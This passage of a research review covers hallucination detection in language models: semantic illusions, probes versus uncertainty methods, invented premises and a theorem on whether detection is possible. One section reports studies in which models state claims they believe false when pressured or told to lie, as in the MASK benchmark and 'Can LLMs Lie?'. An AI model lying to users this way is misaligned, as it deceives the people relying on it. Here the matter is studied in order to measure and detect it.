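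Luck probably doesn't explain most semantic illusions. For the typical one, Llama was right on 13% of the 30 rephrasings (four of them) and Gemma on 17%. A model guessing at random among 20 years would get four or more right only about 6% of the time. But half of Llama's semantic illusions had a rate of 13% or lower, and those with the lowest rates are hard to distinguish from guesses. Luck is especially hard to rule out for questions with few plausible answers.

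A grading mistake could have the same effect as a lucky guess, because marking one wrong reply as right is enough for a persistent error to count as a semantic illusion. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human labels for 900 answers and found that automatic graders agreed with a person much less than two people agreed with each other. Short answers should reduce this problem, since many of the disagreements were about true details that the reference answer left out.

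Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, set a much stricter standard, asking each question six times and counting the answer as known only if the model was right every time. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B was always right on 66.0% of questions, never right on 30.6%, and sometimes right on only 3.4%. They then asked the known questions again with other ordinary prompts. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", the model changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the correct polar bear to the Arctic fox.

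With the most realistic prompts, Llama got 5.2% of the known questions wrong, or 3.4% of all the questions. It never got another 30.6% right, so only about one error in ten occurred despite knowledge. Counting every question in between as an error despite knowledge would raise that share to 18%, still far below the 62% that Kim and colleagues classed as semantic illusions. The two experiments used different questions and prompts, but much of the difference probably comes from how much evidence each required to count a model as knowing something.

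*Inside-Out* (2025) proposes another standard, that a model knows a fact if it scores the correct answers above every plausible wrong one. This standard uses the model's scores for all the candidate answers, so a single lucky reply would not be enough.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a persistent error doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. In tests of 13 models, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had stored but could not recall directly. The labelling instructions asked for an answer without an explanation, so some errors labelled persistent might disappear if the model could reason first.

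### Which signals find which errors?

Kim and colleagues grouped the seven uncertainty-based methods by the signal they use. Methods based on verbal uncertainty were best at detecting uncertain errors and worst at detecting persistent ones. Methods based on internal activations were best at detecting persistent errors, and they detected more persistent errors than semantic illusions. Methods that compare the meanings of repeated answers were best at correcting semantic illusions.

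The groups contain only two, four and three methods, and they overlap. UQ Heads is in both the verbal and activation groups, so the contrast between those groups depends heavily on VUF, the only method in the verbal group alone.

In other studies, detectors that use activations did better on confident errors, though their overall advantage was not always large. Simhi and colleagues studied errors that a model made with high certainty even though it could answer the question correctly. Probes on hidden states were almost as accurate on these errors as usual, while methods based on certainty did much worse than usual. Tan and colleagues also found that probes did better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors.

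In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added hidden states to a strong detector that already combined the information available from the model's output. This raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. These averages could hide a larger gain on persistent errors, especially if such errors are rare.

The advantage on persistent errors seems to conflict with Cheang and colleagues' finding that probes do poorly on associated errors, where a learned but misleading association produces a false answer. But the two sets of errors could be quite different. Most persistent errors became "uncertain" once the model could answer "I don't know", which suggests that it had little relevant knowledge. They may therefore resemble the unassociated errors, which probes detected well. On unassociated errors, the model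 spread its probability over many possible answers, as it would if it were guessing.

Some associated errors may be semantic illusions instead. Kim and colleagues suggest that semantic illusions arise when associations in the prompt outweigh the facts, and different wording might weaken the association enough for the model to answer correctly. Other associated errors may be among the 4% that models asserted even when invited to express doubt. Training a model to refuse worked badly on associated errors, which would fit this explanation.

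If so, activations should help with most of the original persistent errors but much less with that last 4%. This is untested because neither paper sorted its errors by the other's method. Researchers could check by applying the attention-blocking test from Cheang and colleagues to the errors that remain after the invitation. If most of these were associated errors, a probe would probably miss many of them.

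## Where do the three categories break down?

Some outputs fit several of the three categories, and some fit none. A model can have each fact it needs and still choose the wrong answer, or calculate correctly with a made-up number. It can also hedge an invented claim, give one answer to a neutral question and contradict it under pressure, or give an outdated answer. Detectors designed for ordinary hallucinations miss many of these cases. A detector trained only on true statements can't always work, even in theory.

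### Knowing both facts but choosing wrongly

A learned association can mislead a model even when it knows the fact that settles the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests for this with Scientist QA, a set of questions that each ask the model to choose between two scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists, then added a fact that rules one out. The paper illustrates the idea by describing a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the candidates. The last detail rules out Einstein, but a model that strongly associates him with relativity may choose him anyway.

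Four models answered 2,925 of these questions at two reasoning settings each. They also answered separate probe questions about the deciding facts. The table shows five of the eight combinations of model and setting. Both facts count as known if the model answered both probes correctly.

| Model and setting | Wrong overall | Wrong when both facts known | Wrong otherwise | Share of errors with both facts known |
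|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.1% | 78.1% |

Missing knowledge made errors more likely for every model, but models also made many errors when they knew the relevant facts. The last column partly reflects how much each model knows. Gemini answered both probes correctly on 97% of the questions, so few of its errors could have come from missing facts. The third column is a better measure of how often a model fails to use what it knows.

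Claude's results suggest that many of these errors were failures to combine facts. More reasoning cut its error rate from 19.0% to 2.6% when it could recall both facts, but only from 39.7% to 28.9% otherwise. The benefit was small for GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse with more reasoning. As with semantic illusions, a model can make these errors even when it gives the right fact in answer to another question, although that answer can also be a lucky guess.

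With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model got more than 3.4% of the questions wrong, and six of the eight combinations made no errors. A profile helps both a model that never knew the facts and one that knew them but failed to use them, so only the separate probes distinguish these two causes of the errors made without profiles.

The paper attributes the errors to associations between particular people and particular awards, jobs or fields, but it can't confirm this because the models' training data is not public. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions, but every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest, so the models weren't simply choosing the more famous scientist.

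These errors are hard to detect without outside evidence. On answers by Llama 3.1 8B, three detectors based on hidden states had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and three based on uncertainty had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58. MiniCheck, a program that checks claims against documents, scored 0.987 when it had the candidates' full profiles to compare. But the question is easy with the profiles available, so the score shows the value of looking up the answer and doesn't show that MiniCheck can recognise a reasoning error.

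A model can also choose wrongly without stating anything false. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because the distance is short. Fact-checking would not catch this mistake, because the distance is correct. The answer fails to account for the purpose of the trip, which requires bringing the car. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

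### Correct calculations with an invented number

A model can reason validly from an invented premise, and sometimes the user supplies that premise. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported statements to questions about grade-school maths problems. One question asked for a total in dollars, but the problem gave no prices. When told that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the total could not be determined. When told instead that Jones sold each item for $3, it multiplied by 14 and answered $42. The original problem supported neither statement, but only the price let the model calculate a total.

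A usable statement made four models, with about 2 billion to 26 billion parameters, less likely to call the question unanswerable. The share of responses that did so fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. For the largest model, it fell from 91% to 79% when the statement concerned someone in the problem, while the share that gave an answer rose from 23% to 49%.

Answering $42 isn't necessarily a mistake. The user supplied the price and didn't ask the model to check it, so the model may just be working out what would follow if the price were right. Madiraju accepts this reading. In some responses to questions about a passage on the Normans, however, models wrote "The passage states" before repeating the invented premise. The passage didn't state it, so those responses misreported their source, even if the arithmetic that followed was correct.

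The largest model's figures of 79% and 49% add up to 128%, so at least 28% of its responses must have both called the question unanswerable and answered it. Some of these may be incoherent. Others may be the best possible response, such as "The problem gives no price, but at $3 each the total would be $42," which points out the missing price and then reasons correctly from an assumed one. The scoring searched for set phrases, so it could not distinguish good responses from incoherent ones.

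Questions can also contain plainly false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a model that runs on users' own devices. The model confidently invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. Three comparable models did so 43 to 62 percentage points less often. The first model declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

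Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably expose a false premise. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), reasoning made models slightly more accurate, but they still left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged when the question strongly presupposed them.

### False steps before a right answer

A chain of thought can contain a false number and still lead to the right answer. Madiraju tested the smaller Gemma model by changing one intermediate value in its chain of thought and having it continue. The model still reached the right answer in 19% of cases when the change came early, 23% when it came midway and 35% when it came late. Deleting the value instead did less harm, with the model right in 42%, 78% and 98% of cases. The model pointed out the wrong number only 34% of the time.

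Step-level verification should reject a false step, but it doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on that step. Suppose a model writes, "The shop opened in 1951. Ana's four pens cost £12, so she gets £8 change from £20." The model could have made up the date or the price, and either would be a hallucination, but of the two, only the price affects the conclusion. A single label for the whole output would hide this difference. One way to tell whether the conclusion depends on a doubtful statement is to delete the statement and see whether the rest still supports the answer.

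Madiraju also had models judge worked solutions containing a fabricated supporting fact. The largest model rejected 29% of them, compared with 2% of the intact solutions. The smaller models rejected at most 21%. But the models were asked only whether the answer followed, and an answer can follow from a fabricated fact, so some approvals were reasonable judgements of validity even though the solutions were unsound.

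Asking a model to check the question first can make its responses worse. When the smaller Gemma model had to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%. It also correctly rejected only 5% of contradictory questions, down from 30%. This was one prompt on one small model, so other instructions might work better.

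### Hedged inventions and routine caveats

Suppose a lawyer asks for a precedent and a model replies, "You may want to look at *Harlow v. Dunmore*, though I'm not certain of the name." If no such case exists, the model has invented the case but hasn't presented it as known. By the definition used here, this is expressed uncertainty, not a hallucination, though the lawyer may still waste an hour searching for the case.

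A hedge can also apply to the wrong part of a sentence. "Sotorasib, which chemists in Leeds discovered in 1987, probably blocks KRAS G12C" casts doubt on the correct claim and states the invented history as fact. A detector that gives the sentence one confidence score can't represent that only one of the claims is hedged. A checker has to separate the two claims and keep "probably" attached to the second.

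Some caveats say almost nothing about the answer they accompany. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and adds "please verify this information" to 95% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. The caveat then raises the chance of an error only from 20% to

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 21%.

The warning is true and may be sensible advice, but it doesn't help the reader choose which answers to verify.

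Doubt can also appear in the reasoning without affecting the conclusion. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* manually analyzes 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. Anyone who saw only the final answer could have missed that doubt. Treating the whole output as uncertain would also be misleading if the answer was firm.

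### When a model says what it doesn't believe

A model that gives a false answer may be able to give the right one. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is meant to convince someone. They count an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a false one. This lets them test for belief without settling whether models believe things as people do.

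MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer. The test works in three steps.

1. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a reason to misstate the claim, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that would benefit.
2. In separate prompts, the researchers ask about the claim neutrally three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers fit together.
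3. A language-model judge works out which version of the claim each response supports, and a program compares the results.

One of the claims is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%, so the claim is true. Here is how MASK would classify some possible responses:

| Answer when asked neutrally | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% every time | Above 5% | Honest and accurate |
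| Above 5% every time | Below 5% | Lie |
| Below 5% every time | Below 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Below 5% every time | Above 5% | Lie, although the statement is true |
| Sometimes above, sometimes below | Below 5% | No belief, so not a lie |
| Above 5% every time | "Some people say it was low" | Evasive, so not a lie |

The third row could be a self-consistent error, which MASK counts as honest. The second row meets this report's definition of hallucination, which concerns the output and not the motive, but Ren and colleagues exclude lies from hallucination. Readers can't draw that distinction from the statement alone, because the second and third rows contain the same statement.

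In the 2025 results, the models lied on between 27% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2). Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more often. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The automated labels matched human labels on 86% of 150 sampled examples. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its reply matched their label 84% of the time.

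Some of these statements may not be lies. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK's prompts include requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and to produce disinformation. A model that complies may be following instructions without trying to deceive the user, although the text could deceive someone else. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't test for it in each response. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that role-play makes it unclear what counts as a knowing falsehood, and that a model's beliefs may change. If the pressure prompt changes what the model believes, a false statement that looks like a lie could be sincere. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by avoiding prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

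A detector that tests for ignorance would miss many lies. For example, a model acting as a salesperson might know that a heater has a recalled part but tell every customer it has no known faults. Its repeated answers would agree, so semantic entropy would be zero. A probe that detects whether the model knows about the heater wouldn't flag the answer either, because the model does know about it. Checking the recall notice would show that the answer was false, but not whether the model was lying or mistaken.

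Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, measure lying and ordinary error separately:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(right answer, given an ordinary prompt)

P(lying) = 1 − P(right answer, given a reason to lie).

The second quantity also includes answers that the model would have got wrong anyway. To exclude these in one experiment, Huan and colleagues chose questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong less than 10% of the time normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. They then disabled 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. This reduced its false answers to the usual error rate, so the model still had the knowledge and could use it.

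Some lies do vary. When the researchers told Llama to lie about the capital of Australia, its intermediate layers produced both Sydney and Melbourne before it answered. If its final answers varied similarly, semantic entropy would flag them, but for the wrong reason, since the model can give the correct answer, Canberra. Lies with only one obvious alternative, such as denying a fault, would be harder to detect this way.

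### Outdated, ambiguous and contested answers

An answer can become false without the model changing. In November 2023, the UK raised the amount above which political parties must declare a donation from £7,500 to £11,180. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, a chatbot still gave the old figure. The chatbot hadn't invented that figure, and an old web page would support it. To catch the error, a checker has to know both the source's content and when it was current.

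The British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked for such problems in 2026 by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. In its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

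Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. Several also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied across the whole UK. Inconsistency was less common, with a handful of clear failures.

Asking a question daily reveals problems that asking it ten times in one minute would miss, but changes in the answers are harder to interpret. A different answer on Monday might come from random sampling, an update to the chatbot, a new web page or a real change in the law. Only the first is confabulation in the sense used here. An answer that stays the same for ten weeks can become wrong if the rules change. With 22 questions, the study can show that these failures occur but not how common they are in ordinary use.

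An ambiguous question can make a detector based on semantic entropy unreliable. NHS prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but many adults in England pay for them. Suppose a model answers the question "Are prescriptions free in the UK?" ten times, and five answers describe England and five describe Wales. The semantic entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, even though every answer is true of the place it describes. If all ten answers are "No", the entropy is zero, but that answer would mislead someone in Wales.

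*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) also criticises semantic entropy for mistaking a variety of valid answers for uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that measured uncertainty mixes gaps in a model's knowledge with ambiguity in the question, and reports that information about ambiguity helps predict errors. Its method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear. Where those labels exist, a system could ask "Which part of the UK?" instead of flagging the answers as unreliable.

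On contested questions, a hedge can describe disagreement among researchers rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. "Researchers disagree about how far voter ID reduces turnout" can be a confident and accurate report, and a more decisive answer wouldn't necessarily be better. Comparing the model's confidence with a single reference answer makes little sense here, because there may be no agreed answer.

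### Could a perfect detector exist?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that a detector given only true examples cannot, in general, find out whether a model makes any errors at all. This holds even if every statement is clearly true or false and the detector has unlimited time. The result differs from Kalai and colleagues' lower bound, which concerns how often a base model makes errors.

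The detector starts with a list of possible worlds, one of which is the real world. Each world is defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector receives true statements about the real world one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether the model could produce a particular statement. After each example, it must decide whether the model can produce anything false. It achieves detection in the limit if its verdicts are all correct from some point on, even if it never identifies that point.

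Imagine an endless row of numbered lamps. Either all of them work, or only the first *n* do, for some *n*. A model claims that every lamp works. A detector sees only true statements of the form "Lamp 3 works". An adversary can defeat any such detector.

1. It repeats "Lamp 1 works". If no other lamp works, the model is wrong, so a successful detector must eventually report a hallucination.
2. As soon as the detector does so, the adversary adds "Lamp 2 works" and repeats that. Perhaps only two lamps work, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination again.
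3. The adversary continues in the same way with lamp 3, lamp 4 and so on.

Eventually every lamp appears, so all the lamps work and the model was right. But the detector has wrongly reported a hallucination infinitely many times, so it never settled on the correct verdict. If it had stopped reporting hallucinations, the adversary could have stopped adding lamps, and the detector would have been wrong about that world instead. The argument adapts one from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learning languages from examples.

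Karbasi and colleagues prove that, in general, detection in the limit is possible exactly when a learner could work out from true statements alone which world is real. A learner that identifies the real world can check the model's statements against it. Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify the real world. It discards any candidate world that lacks a true statement it has seen, then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if that world were the model's output. The detector eventually rejects any candidate that contains a false statement, and the learner picks the first one left.

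Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when such identification is possible. One world is smaller than another if its true statements are only some of the other's. Every world on the list must have a finite set of true statements that aren't all true in any smaller world on the list. The world in which all the lamps work has no such set, because any finite number of lamps that work in it also work in a smaller world where the later ones are broken.

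The paper illustrates the difficulty with a different example, which appears to be mistaken, though this doesn't affect the theorem. The example's possible worlds are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and the paper states that no detector works for them. But a detector can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. If the real world is the multiples of 2, this divisor settles at 2 by the time the number 2 appears. The detector can then look for any number from the model that isn't a multiple of 2.

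Labelled false statements make detection possible. If every statement eventually appears with a correct label of true or false, the detector can report no hallucination until it sees a statement labelled false that the model could produce, then report a hallucination from then on. In the lamp example, the label "Lamp 8 works: false" would settle whether the model hallucinates. This strategy works for every list of possible worlds, but a verdict of "no hallucination" is always provisional because the next label could overturn it.

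Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training detectors and models with human feedback. The support is limited because their detector never has to generalise. It detects an error only after someone has labelled the exact statement that the model got wrong. A useful probe has to learn from a few thousand labelled answers and then judge new ones. The paper leaves open how many labels that takes and what happens if some are wrong.

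Several of the theorem's assumptions favor the detector. It has unlimited computation and perfectly accurate examples, and no statement is outdated, ambiguous or contested. The paper argues that if detection fails under these conditions, it should be harder in practice. But the detector also lacks information that real detectors use. In the theorem, a model's output is only a set of possible statements, with no prompts, probabilities or hidden states, so the detector can't measure how often answers disagree. It also can't search for evidence about a particular claim.

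The theorem's goal also differs from a practical detector's. It is to detect whether a model ever produces a falsehood, and current models are already known to do so. A user wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong, and can tolerate some mistakes by the detector. A detector that caught 95% of errors with few false alarms would be very useful, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a weaker, more practical goal, which is to detect whether a model hallucinates more often than some chosen limit.
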